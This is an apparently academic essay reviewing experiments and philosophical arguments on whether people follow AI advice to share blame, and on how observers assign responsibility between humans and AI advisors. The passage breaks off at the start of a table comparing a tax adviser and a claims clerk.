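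Participants considered human advisors more responsible than algorithmic ones, and how responsible an advisor seemed affected whether they preferred the human, even after accounting for how competent they thought the advisors were. The disclaimer changed how responsible the human seemed but not the algorithm. This may be because people never thought an algorithm could carry much responsibility, or because its ratings started lower on the scale and had less room to fall.

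Participants received the disclaimer at random, so it probably caused the change in responsibility ratings. The evidence that these ratings affected the choice of advisor is weaker, because the ratings themselves were not randomized. Someone who prefers human advisors for another reason, such as wanting to ask questions, may also think of them as more responsible. Participants had also answered questions about responsibility just before choosing, which may have prompted them to consider it.

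If Gazit and colleagues are right, the wish to share blame mostly leads people to choose human advisors over AI. The bench manager can consult the forecasting software or the company's sales analyst, and if she wants someone to share the blame for a bad forecast, she should ask the analyst. A company that saw its managers avoiding the software might conclude that they distrusted its accuracy, when they wanted an advisor who could face the director's questions with them.

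A sense of responsibility also seems to make people less receptive to advice of any kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions* (2022) reports that managers who feel highly responsible for a decision are less likely to accept recommendations, and that this effect differs between AI and human sources. In the forecasting experiment, managers who felt more responsible also made larger adjustments. But the adjustments could have caused the feeling of responsibility, since people have more reason to feel that a figure is theirs when they have changed it themselves.

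### Advice to lie

A manager's sales forecast can turn out wrong, but moral decisions often have no later result that shows whether they were right. Advice can still make a selfish choice easier to justify, and Leib and her colleagues tested whether advice from an AI does this as well as advice from a person.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) first paid 367 people to write advice for strangers who would roll a die in private and report the result. Some writers earned a bonus if their reader reported honestly, others if the reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on these texts to write similar advice. They screened both sets of texts for quality and gave them to new participants, who could earn £0.50 for reporting a one and £3 for reporting a six. One participant in ten was actually paid.

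The experiment included 1,817 of these participants. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some lied without being advised to. Advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when an AI had written it and 4.58 when a person had. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whether an AI or a person had written it. These participants knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI, and they did no better than chance when asked to guess which. Other participants were told the source, which made no difference. Those who knew that an AI was advising them to lie reported an average of 4.61.

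Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility for their reports between themselves and the advisor, from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the advisor's). Among those who knew the source of the advice, the average was 28 for AI advisors and 27 for human ones. Participants kept most of the responsibility, but they gave about as much to an AI as to a person. This is the clearest evidence against Bonaccio and Dalal's claim.

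Participants who assigned more responsibility to the advisor did not report higher rolls, after the researchers controlled for their other answers, so people did not necessarily take the advice in order to share responsibility. Participants who believed that lying about the roll was common or justifiable tended to report higher rolls, and those who had read advice to lie were more likely to hold both beliefs. So the advice seems to have worked mainly by making the lie look acceptable. But participants answered these questions after reporting their rolls, and some may have decided that lying was justifiable because they had just lied.

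Nobody could know whether a particular participant had lied, so participants had no reason to fear blame from others. The experiment measured how they saw responsibility afterwards, but did not vary how much blame they could expect.

### Moral advice from an untrustworthy source

If people used AI advice as an excuse, they might not care much whether it was any good. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked people in the United States to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter has to hire one of two applicants. She thinks the stranger is more suitable but feels an obligation to her friend. In the other scenarios, a prosecutor chooses which of two suspicious firms to raid, and an official chooses who gets a place on a kidney waiting list.

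Before deciding, participants learned whether an advisor considered it acceptable to favour the friend. The advisor was a person or an algorithm, and the researchers varied how trustworthy it was. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). In the table, answers below 50 count as favouring the friend.

| Advisor | Participants | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable |
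|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 310 | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 323 | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 309 | 32% | 21% |
| Convicted criminal | 330 | 27% | 28% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 321 | 36% | 15% |

People ignored the criminal's advice but not that of the algorithm that imitated criminals. The algorithm's influence was not statistically different from an impartial person's. The comparison between the algorithm and the criminal is flawed because participants were not randomly assigned to them. Krügel and colleagues tested the algorithm first and the human criminal later, and the later group included more men. But adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes reduced the gap in influence only from 15.9 to 14.2 points on the scale.

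The decision-maker in the scenario could not have used the algorithm as cover, because nobody would ever learn whether she had followed its advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that participants assumed the algorithm could be trusted because they wanted relief from a hard choice. Participants may also have assumed that nobody would offer an ethics tool without checking that it worked, a benefit of the doubt they would not give a criminal.

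Most participants seem not to have noticed that the advice influenced them. Between 21% and 26% thought they would have judged differently without it, while 51% to 60% thought most other participants would have. People who don't think advice has changed their minds are unlikely to be following it as a calculated way to spread blame. They may not want to admit the influence, but their answers fit an unplanned process better than a strategy.

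### Leaving a machine's bad decision in place

An advisor speaks before the person decides, but *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) examines what happens when a decision can be corrected after it is made. In some of its online experiments the machine could correct the person's decision, and in others the person could correct the machine's.

People made much the same decisions whether a machine or another human was checking them. When their job was to correct the machine, they took advantage of its unethical decisions by letting them stand. This is even more comfortable than turning a dial towards profit, as people did in the die-roll experiments on delegation, because they can do nothing instead of having to request something.

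People have an obvious reason to leave a decision alone when they profit from it. To judge how much the machine made this easier, we need to know how readily people would exploit the same decision if a human partner had made it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the usual remedy of having a person approve the machine's decisions, since that person may also profit from them.

*Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals* offers a way to interpret these findings. It distinguishes AI systems that influence people, as role models or advisors, from those that enable unethical behaviour, as partners or delegates. It proposes that AI advisors may not yet corrupt people more than human advisors do, whereas AI partners and delegates let people profit while feeling good about themselves. The findings on die-roll advice fit the first proposal, and those on uncorrected machine decisions fit the second.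 A person who follows an AI's advice to lie still has to tell the lie herself, so she has less room to shift the blame.

### When an algorithm makes managers more careful

An AI advisor sometimes makes people feel more responsible. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports three experiments in which more than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. The managers took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when the recommendation came from an algorithm than when it came from the human resources department. In morally neutral situations, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

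According to the university, a manager can tell herself the recruiting specialists know best and must have had their reasons. She can't think of an algorithm this way, so she knows the decision will be hers and is more careful about it. In another article, *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, the university offers a different explanation, that public debate about AI has primed managers to think of ethics whenever AI is involved.

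These explanations lead to different predictions. If managers are careful because they are used to hearing that AI is dangerous, the effect should fade as AI becomes an ordinary part of office work. If they are careful because they can't share responsibility with a machine, the effect should last as long as they see AI as a tool, and weaken if they begin to treat it more like a colleague.

A simpler explanation may be that a human resources department has expertise in recruitment and the authority to set rules for it, which an algorithm lacks. A manager may reasonably assume that the department has checked whether the use of personal data is allowed. To isolate the effect of a machine, a study would have to compare it with a person who has no more authority than the machine does. The university says that working with AI can lead to more prudent decisions in certain contexts, but these results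 concern how responsible managers felt, and a manager can feel fully responsible and still use the data.

### Why the results differ

Differences in who served as the human alternative to the AI, and in whether anyone could have blamed the participant, explain much of the disagreement between the experiments.

| Study | Human alternative | Possible blame | AI compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
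| Aschauer and colleagues | Marketing expert | The board demands a justification | Followed less when blamable |
| Gazit and colleagues | Human advisor in medicine or finance | Imagined | Seen as less responsible |
| Poznań University of Economics and Business | Human resources department | Imagined | Leaves the manager feeling more responsible |
| Leib and colleagues | Anonymous participant | None, the roll is private | No difference |
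| Krügel and colleagues | Impartial person | None, nobody learns of the advice | No clear difference |

In the first three studies, the human advisor had a role in which others could ask for an explanation of the advice. People treated this advisor as better able to carry responsibility than the AI, or followed the advisor more when blame was at stake. The anonymous participant in the die-roll experiment and the impartial person in the dilemma about the friend had no such role, and the AI did about as well as they did. So being human may matter less than having a position that involves answering for one's advice. Five studies that differ in many other ways can't establish this, but it would explain why people gave as much responsibility to an AI as to a stranger, while managers preferred an expert as protection from blame.

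On this view, an AI could become a better scapegoat if some person or institution were responsible for it. Aschauer and colleagues note that managers in real companies can try to blame the people who programmed the system. In Kentucky, judges became more lenient after a law recommended leniency, and the legislature was responsible for that recommendation. The bench manager might likewise be better protected by software that her director chose and paid for than by a chatbot she found herself, because he would have to question his own choice before he could question hers.

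The kind of decision matters too, but AI advice had different effects even on two moral decisions. Moral advice from an AI gave people licence to lie about a die roll, while a recommendation from an algorithm made managers feel more responsible for the use of private data. The difference may be that the die-rollers had to satisfy only their own consciences, whereas the managers imagined a workplace in which someone might later object and reject their excuse.

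The forecasting experiment was the only one in which following the advice removed a penalty. Gazit and colleagues also tried to change how far people could share responsibility, but their disclaimer had a clear effect only on ratings. Leib and colleagues asked about responsibility afterwards, and Krügel and colleagues ruled out outside blame in their dilemma. The evidence on whether the chance to share blame makes people comply more with AI advice therefore comes mainly from the forecasting experiment, which found no increase on average.

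### Newer experiments and conversational AI

A more recent experiment suggests why AI advice can influence people without shielding them much from blame. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to imagine being assistant physicians deciding between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from other clinicians, some human and some AI. Each symptom and each diagnosis had a two-in-three chance of being right.

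Each piece of evidence for appendicitis doubles the odds, and each piece against it halves them. If the symptom and one clinician both point to appendicitis, participants should put the odds at 4 to 1, an 80% probability, whether the clinician is a person or a machine. If they give a human diagnosis more weight, greater accuracy can't be the reason.

Zhong and colleagues found that AI clinicians were about as influential as human ones as sources of evidence, but that participants gave the humans some weight beyond what the evidence justified. They call this normative influence, the effect of other people's opinions apart from the information they contain. It disappeared in a second study, where the advisors differed in accuracy. A feeling that a human colleague shares responsibility for a diagnosis may partly explain the extra weight, but the experiment varied the kind and number of advisors,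 not who would be blamed for a mistake.

The AI clinicians were abstract labels that could not talk. The managers in the forecasting experiment only read a description of their AI, and the die-rollers read a short text they could not reply to. So none of these experiments let people talk with an AI while also varying how much blame they could expect. A chatbot can give reasons for a forecast and respond to criticism, and Aschauer and colleagues thought these abilities would make an AI easier to blame. If they are right, the exemption might have had more effect on managers who were talking to a current chatbot.

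Conversing with an AI could also make it less useful for avoiding blame. When the bench manager asks a colleague for advice in the corridor, only the two of them know what she said. A chatbot may keep a record, and if she had typed that she expected to sell 110 benches, she would find it hard to tell her director later that she had expected to sell 140.

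## How far observers shift blame from the human to the AI

When the director of the bench company hears that the software predicted 140, he may blame the forecasting manager less for the 25 unsold benches. He may also think that someone with her experience should have known better. Strategic trust helps the manager only if he blames her less for following bad advice than for ignoring good advice.

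Scholars have predicted both that people can deflect blame by following an AI and that they will be blamed for its failures. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored, so the judge is safer adopting the recommendation and citing it afterwards. Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Feier and colleagues cite, worries that people will become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for accidents outside their control.

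### Judges who follow or override an algorithm

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested a case much like Surden's. Americans read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver kills a pedestrian while driving drunk. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge agreed, or that it had recommended prison and the judge disagreed. In other versions, the advice came from an experienced probation officer, or from the officer and the algorithm together. Participants then rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

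The first study combined two samples totaling 2,765 people. Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's bad advice more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale (roughly 0.8 points on a ten-point scale). They also blamed a judge who overrode its good advice more than one who decided alone, by about 6% (roughly 0.5 points). Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

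Surden's argument depends on judges being blamed less for following a recommendation than for overriding it, since they must do one or the other once it is on the record. In this study, following the advice drew slightly more blame than overriding it, if anything, and the difference was not statistically significant. The source of the advice made no clear difference either.

All these effects are small. In a second study, with 1,423 people and only the algorithm as advisor, blame again rose slightly in both cases, but neither increase was significant. The first study also found no effect on how likely people were to vote for the judge. The algorithm probably didn't protect the judge or do much harm.

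Blame also varied with how much people trusted experts, however. In the second study, people who trusted experts most put about 33% more blame on a judge who overrode the algorithm than people who trusted experts least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting blamed him about 17% less, although this difference was not statistically reliable. So following advice may protect people from blame when those judging them trust the advisor. If the director chose the forecasting software himself and is proud of it, the manager has more reason to fear overriding it than the average result suggests.

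Ozer and colleagues also asked whether the judge should have relied more on his own judgement. People who read that he had followed the algorithm were more likely to think so, and people who thought so blamed him more. In their statistical model, this belief accounted for about two thirds of the effect of following the algorithm on blame, but that effect was too small to be significant, and participants answered after learning that a pedestrian had died. It is still natural to object that a judge should use his own judgement, and one participant wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The same objection applies to anyone who could have decided alone, because relying on a machine looks more like neglect when the person was well able to decide without it.

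### Punishing people who acted on advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), observers had to pay to punish real people, whereas blaming a fictional judge on a questionnaire is free. First, 60 participants chose either to keep 100 points, worth £4, or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option.

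Then 633 Americans judged every combination of advice and choice. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point took three from the decision-maker. They also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor on a scale from 0 (decision-maker) to 100 (advisor). When someone had chosen selfishly without advice, observers spent 5.41 points on average.

| What the selfish decision-maker did | Points spent, human advisor | Points spent, AI advisor | Advisor's responsibility, human | Advisor's responsibility, AI |
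|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 | 37.8 | 35.7 |
| Rejected advice to be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 | 15.9 | 16.6 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and rejecting generous advice increased it by about 13%. In the threshold model of the manager's choice, s would then be about 0.2 and o about 0.13, and the threshold in the model's first example would fall from 0.50 to 0.43. So advice gave some protection, but the sums were small, and a selfish decision-maker who had followed advice kept about 13 pence more than one who had received none.

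Whether the advisor was human or an AI made no detectable difference to the punishment. After selfish advice, the results rule out an average difference of more than about a third of a point. Observers held a human advisor more responsible than an AI by only about 2 points out of 100, whereas following the advice instead of rejecting it shifted about 20 points of responsibility to the advisor. The content of the advice had a much larger effect than the type of advisor.

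Leib and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which holds that people attribute an action either to the person's character or to her circumstances. If someone acts selfishly after reading advice to be selfish, the advice partly explains her choice. Advice to be generous can't explain a selfish choice, so observers attribute the choice to her character.

That explanation doesn't cover all the results. Observers also spent slightly more on punishing people who had been generous against selfish advice (about 2.2 points) than people who had been generous without advice (1.9). Those people had done nothing obviously wrong, so some observers may dislike it when someone ignores advice. Each observer also judged ten cases in a row, which makes differences between the cases easy to notice, whereas a director who hears about a single bad forecast has nothing to compare it with.

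*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT, also reports that people hold a human decision-maker less responsible when an AI contributed to the decision. Participants read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. AI advice reduced the responsibility they assigned to the human about as much as advice from another person did, even though they expected the AI to be less accurate in these fields. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is evidence that responsibility falls but not of how much.

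Both of these results differ from the one about the judge, possibly because they concern motives. If an official turns down a black applicant, people want to know whether he is prejudiced, and a system's advice to do so is some evidence that he isn't. Similarly, selfish advice makes a selfish choice look less like greed. Nobody suspected the judge in the drunk-driving case of bad motives. His fault was poor judgement, and relying on someone else's judgement is a poor defence to that charge. The unsold benches are also a failure of judgement, so if this explanation is right, the manager should get about as little protection as the judge did. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies the kind of wrong while keeping the advice the same.

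### AI that does more of the work

Observers hold people much less responsible when the AI has done most of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read one of three versions of a scenario, 100 per version, in which a legal decision gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and of the AI separately, from 1 to 7.

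| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

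The reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points, by far the largest shift of blame away from a person in any of these experiments. But as Liu and Li stress, each version also gave the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to intervene than the one before, and readers' ratings of her control over the decision fell from 5.07 to 3.32. Readers who held the reviewer in the last version less responsible may just have understood that she had less to do with the decision, which is different from accepting an excuse from someone who had full control.

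The middle version is closest to the manager's situation, since she could look at her order book and submit any figure. Readers of that version still held the reviewer more responsible than the AI. The experiment had no version without AI, so it can't measure how much blame the AI's advice removes in total. It also had no version in which the reviewer rejected the recommendation. Liu and Li don't explain in their records why they left out 18 of 318 people, though excluding so few could hardly account for a difference this large.

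In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared drivers who had full control and an AI assistant that was either active or inactive. Of 746 participants, 388 read about a crash and 358 about a crash that the driver avoided. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate their agreement that the driver was responsible and, separately, that the assistant was.

After a crash, an active assistant lowered the driver's responsibility rating by 28 points and raised its own by 47, but the driver's was still 68 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, an active assistant lowered her rating by 43 points and raised its own by 137, making the two about equally responsible. Because the assistant received more credit than blame, someone who uses an AI to avoid blame may lose more credit when it is right than the blame she avoids when it is wrong. Arguments about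 scapegoats tend to leave out this loss of credit.

Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash scenario with an aid that did not use AI. These participants did not hold the aid any more responsible when it was active. They rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower, but this difference was not significant in the main analysis. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with a mechanical tool. The evidence for this is good in the ratings of the machine but weaker in the ratings of the driver, because the gap between the 17-point drop here and the 28-point drop in the other, larger experiment could easily be due to chance.

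They also found that it made no difference whether the AI assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel. This counts a little against Aschauer and colleagues' suggestion that an AI that can express itself makes a better scapegoat, although a spoken driving instruction is very different from a conversation.

### Delegates that fail

When someone delegates a whole decision to a machine, observers might reasonably attribute a failure to the machine. Feier and colleagues tested this in a German laboratory with 149 people. Participants solved ten picture puzzles, and one answer, chosen at random, determined whether another participant received a bonus. They could use their own answers or delegate the task. One group could delegate to another participant, and the other group to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

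The participants who stood to receive the bonus could add up to 40 units (€4) to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 40 away. They set an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened.

| | Failed with own answer | Failed after delegating | Succeeded with own answer | Succeeded after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to a person | 7.29 | 8.26 | 20.28 | 20.94 |
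| Could delegate to an algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 | 23.78 | 27.00 |

On average, people rewarded even those who failed, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Compared with those who failed on their own, those who failed after delegating to the algorithm received 4.43 units more (p = 0.041), while those who failed after delegating to a person received only 0.97 more (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people evade punishment in a way that delegating to other people doesn't.

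That conclusion needs a direct comparison between the two gains, which the paper doesn't report. Its figures imply that the difference of about 3.5 units would have a p-value of around 0.2, so it could well be due to chance. People who succeeded after delegating to the algorithm also received 3.22 units more than those who succeeded alone, a difference that wasn't significant but is nearly as large as the one after failure. Perhaps participants approved of using the algorithm regardless of the outcome. Even taken at face value, the gain after a failure was worth only 44 cents.

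Observers disapprove of delegating to a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain how socially appropriate it was to divide £10 with a stranger in each of 11 possible ways. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and half read that the person had left the choice to a large language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they were judging what others would think.

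People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether or not it came from a language model. But they rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ratings for splitting equally and for keeping £6 and giving £4 each fell by about 0.2. The rating for keeping everything fell by about 0.1, though it may have had less room to fall. Selfish splits looked worse when the model made them, whereas they should have looked more acceptable if the model provided an excuse. The equal split also looked worse, which suggests that people objected to the delegation as well as to the result. However, people were rating the act rather than who was responsible for it, and someone can think a split inappropriate and still blame the model for it.

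Niszczota and Antoniou ran a second experiment with 1,505 Americans, using a game in which a player can punish an unfair offer by rejecting it, which leaves both players with nothing. Participants did not rate the appropriateness of rejecting a low offer differently when it came from a language model rather than a person. Oddly, they thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a model than from a person. The low-offer result resembles that of the experiment with the carbon charity, where the advisor's identity made no difference to punishment.

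### Teammates and the larger share of responsibility

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that seems to contradict most of the evidence for shifting blame. In its scenario, a bank employee assesses loan applications with either an AI or a second employee. An internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake but doesn't establish who caused it. Participants divide responsibility on sliders, where 100 means that the first employee is fully responsible.

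In one experiment, 602 observers judged a team that had either falsified clients' financial information or attached the wrong file numbers. The employee received about 65 points for the falsified information when her teammate was an AI and 51 when it was a person. The figures for the wrong file numbers were 65 and 54. A later experiment about discriminatory lending gave a similar result, 64 points with an AI teammate and 55 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their analyses, but the effect appeared in all four of their experiments.

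They argue that observers see the AI as less autonomous because it works within limits that people have set. Observers rated the employee as more autonomous when her teammate was an AI, and this difference statistically accounts for a little under half of the effect. But they gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their first answer. A lack of autonomy also may not prevent blame. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which people successfully shifted blame to a human who had been powerless to act differently.

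The effect comes largely from the comparison with a human colleague. If two employees have the same job and nobody knows who made the mistake, 50 is the obvious answer, and answers clustered around it much more tightly than they did for the team with an AI. The result shows that observers don't treat an AI as an equal colleague, but not that having an AI on the team makes the employee more responsible than she would be working alone. No version had her working alone, and the slider would have had nobody else to share responsibility with her. Observers gave the AI about 35 of the 100 points, less than a human colleague would have received but well above zero.

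### Role, measure and comparison

| Study | Role of the AI | Compared with | Measure | Effect on the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | Advisor | Deciding alone | Blame rating | Slightly more blame, or no change |
| Leib and colleagues | Advisor | No advice | Costly punishment | About a fifth less for following selfish advice |
| Leib and colleagues | Advisor | Human advisor | Costly punishment | No difference |
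| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* | Advisor | Human advisor | Responsibility rating | About the same |
| Liu and Li | From search aid to main analyst | An AI that does less | Responsibility rating | Less responsibility |
| Longin and colleagues | Driving aid | An inactive aid | Responsibility rating | Less responsibility |
| Feier and colleagues | Delegate | Failing on one's own | Change in pay | Slightly higher pay |
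| Nyilasy and colleagues | Teammate | Human teammate | Split of responsibility | More responsibility |

Much of the conflict in the findings comes from comparing the AI with different alternatives. An AI can take some responsibility from a person who would otherwise bear all of it, and still take less than a colleague would. The manager may get less blame if she cites the software than if she cites nothing, and less still if the sales analyst had worked on the forecast with her. An analyst who only advised her would help less, because observers treated human and AI advisors almost alike. A human advisor, like the software, leaves the decision to someone else, while a teammate shares it.

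The AI's role matters mainly because it determines what is left for the human to do. Observers reduced the human's responsibility most for the reviewer who had little left to decide, but not for the judge, who could have refused the algorithm's advice and had a duty to think for himself. People who could have decided alone are usually in the judge's position. They can move closer to the reviewer's position by giving up control, but a director may then ask why they gave it up.

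The way researchers measure blame can make it look more transferable than it is. When participants divide blame between the AI and the human on a slider, every point they give one is taken from the other. When they rated the two separately, the total was not fixed. In the drunk-driving case, they blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge less, and in Liu and Li's experiment the AI's rating rose by 2.77 points while the reviewer's fell by only 1.69. People also may not act on their ratings. In Leib and colleagues' study, observers rated someone who followed an AI as slightly more responsible than someone who followed a person, but they didn't pay to punish the AI's follower more.

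None of these experiments asked participants to judge legal liability as jurors in a malpractice case would, for example by deciding whether a radiologist was negligent for dismissing an AI's warning or for accepting a wrong all-clear. Liu and Li's ratings included legal responsibility, but Liu and Li combined it with blame and other judgements and say that the result does not measure formal liability. Jurors must apply a legal standard, and they may hear experts on what a competent doctor would have done. Small shifts on a rating slider might not change their verdict, or might decide a close case.

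The experiments also don't test how observers react when the decision-maker offers the advice as an excuse. In Ozer's and Leib's experiments, the researchers told participants what the advisor had recommended. The director hears it from the manager, who has an obvious reason to mention it, and he may think less of her for doing so.

### Whether decision-makers predict the reaction

A person can act on strategic trust even if observers would never accept the excuse, as long as she believes they would. The Kentucky judges may be an example, if Albright is right that the recommendation gave them cover. But when Ozer and colleagues asked the public about a judge who had followed an algorithm's recommendation to be lenient, people did not blame the judge any less. Either the Kentucky judges were mistaken about the public, or they had another audience or motive. The cases also differ in that the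 Kentucky recommendation came from the legislature, while computer scientists and criminal justice experts designed the fictional algorithm.

Judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain defendants more often, but Ozer's participants were no less willing to vote for a judge who had overridden such a recommendation. A judge may still be right to worry, since an opponent in a real election could use the pedestrian's death in a campaign advertisement. Some professionals do expect to be blamed for overriding an AI. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable.

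If participants in Feier and colleagues' laboratory experiment had foreseen that they would get off more lightly after a machine's mistake, more of them should have delegated to the algorithm than to a person. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person. The difference was not significant (p = 0.28), and people mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues take this to mean that participants did not anticipate the leniency. However, the difference was in the expected direction, and reliably detecting a gap that size would take about 380 people in each group, five times as many as they had. Participants also had little reason to think about a gain of 44 cents that depended on failing. Nobody asked them what reaction they expected, so the experiment can't show whether they failed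 to anticipate the leniency or didn't care about it.

There is better evidence that people expect disapproval for delegating to an AI. Players in Dvorak and colleagues' games delegated to ChatGPT slightly less often when their partner could tell, and partners who knew ChatGPT was deciding did react badly.

People may underestimate how much responsibility others will assign to them. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last experiment, participants who imagined being the bank employee with an AI teammate gave themselves about 56 points of responsibility, while observers gave the employee 64. With a human teammate, the figures were 45 and 55. Participants were judging who was responsible, not predicting what others would say, but someone who relies on her own sense of a fair share will expect less blame than she gets. The gap was no larger with an AI, so it looks like ordinary self-interest rather than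 a mistake specific to AI.

Managers in Aschauer and colleagues' forecasting experiment seem to have used a human expert as cover but not an AI. They may have been wrong to expect less protection from an AI. Leib and colleagues also predicted that observers would be more lenient towards someone who had followed selfish advice from a human than from an AI, and this prediction was wrong. If real superiors behave like those observers, an AI could have protected the managers just as well. But the observers were strangers punishing greed for a few pence, and a superior judging a bad forecast may react differently.

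## When responsibility is shared in morality and in law

The forecasting manager says that responsibility for the 25 unsold benches was shared. The director may blame her too much or too little, but that does not settle whether she is right. She could mean that somebody else also has to answer for the surplus, or that she has less to answer for herself, and the first can be true even if the second is false.

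Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, describes two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, and neither assassin can defend himself by pointing to the other. Kiener agrees with the philosopher Zimmerman that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", so each person's responsibility does not shrink when others join in.

The case is less clear if the victim dies only because both bullets hit him. This is closer to the bench forecast, since the manager would not have submitted 130 without the software's 140. Each assassin now contributes less than before if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more if it means making a difference, because either could have saved the victim by not shooting. Kiener concludes that blame may vary with a person's contribution, but that a person is either answerable or not.

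So if the software company was careless, the director can question the company as well as the manager, but the manager still needs an excuse based on her own position.

### Conditions for a good excuse

Matthias (2004) holds in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Someone who follows AI advice may not know those facts or may not be able to choose freely.

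The manager's responsibility depends largely on whether she could have known that the advice was bad. She had her own figure of 100 and ten years of sales records, so a forecast of 140 should have made her suspicious, whereas a forecast of 108 based on faulty data would not have. People often know only that a tool is sometimes wrong. Matthias thinks a tool's error rate doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error. But a known error rate is a reason to check, and someone who skips an easy check is responsible for skipping it, even if she couldn't have predicted which answer would be wrong.

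She also needs the time and skill to check. Lack of skill is a poor excuse if she took on work she wasn't qualified to do, but a better one if her employer had her watch a machine for years until she lost the skill.

A person can have a button to override the advice and still not be free to use it. According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), one way to become responsible for what a system does is to be its "knowing, willing, and uncoerced operator". A worker who will lose her job after three overrides is hardly uncoerced. The manager is uncoerced, even though she fears an awkward conversation with her director. She may find it unpleasant to reject the software's figure, but most people would expect her to put up with that as part of her job.

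It also matters who chose the tool. List says that both the people who operate a system and those who authorise it, such as its owner, can be responsible for what it does. If the director bought the forecasting software, he has to answer for buying it, but the manager was still the one who moved from 100 to 130. If she found a chatbot herself, she has to answer for both choosing it and following it.

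Finally, someone else may have vouched for the advice. Matthias compares machines with candles. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode. A manufacturer that describes how its product behaves tells people what they can rely on. Suppose the software company had promised forecasts within 10% of actual sales but concealed tests that showed much larger errors. The manager could then fairly say that the company had misled her.

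But she could say so only if she had believed the promise. If she privately expected to sell 110 benches, the company's false promise didn't mislead her about this forecast. This is a problem for strategic trust in general, because "I relied on the system" is a good excuse only if it is true, and it isn't true of someone who follows advice she doubts in the hope of sharing the blame.

### A tax adviser and a claims clerk

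Two hypothetical cases show how far these conditions can differ. A tax adviser asks a chatbot whether a client may deduct the cost of a garden office. The chatbot's answer is yes, and it cites a rule that doesn't exist. The adviser has a free afternoon and could check the rule in ten minutes, but she sends the answer to the client without checking, and the client later has to pay a penalty as a result.

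A clerk works in a benefits office where software scores claims for signs of fraud. She handles 900 flagged claims in a 7.5-hour shift, which gives her 30 seconds for each. Reading a claimant's file takes four minutes, so reading all 900 would take 60 hours. Her instructions are to suspend every claim that scores above 80. She suspends the payments of a woman who has done nothing wrong.

| | Tax adviser | Claims clerk |
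|---|---|---|
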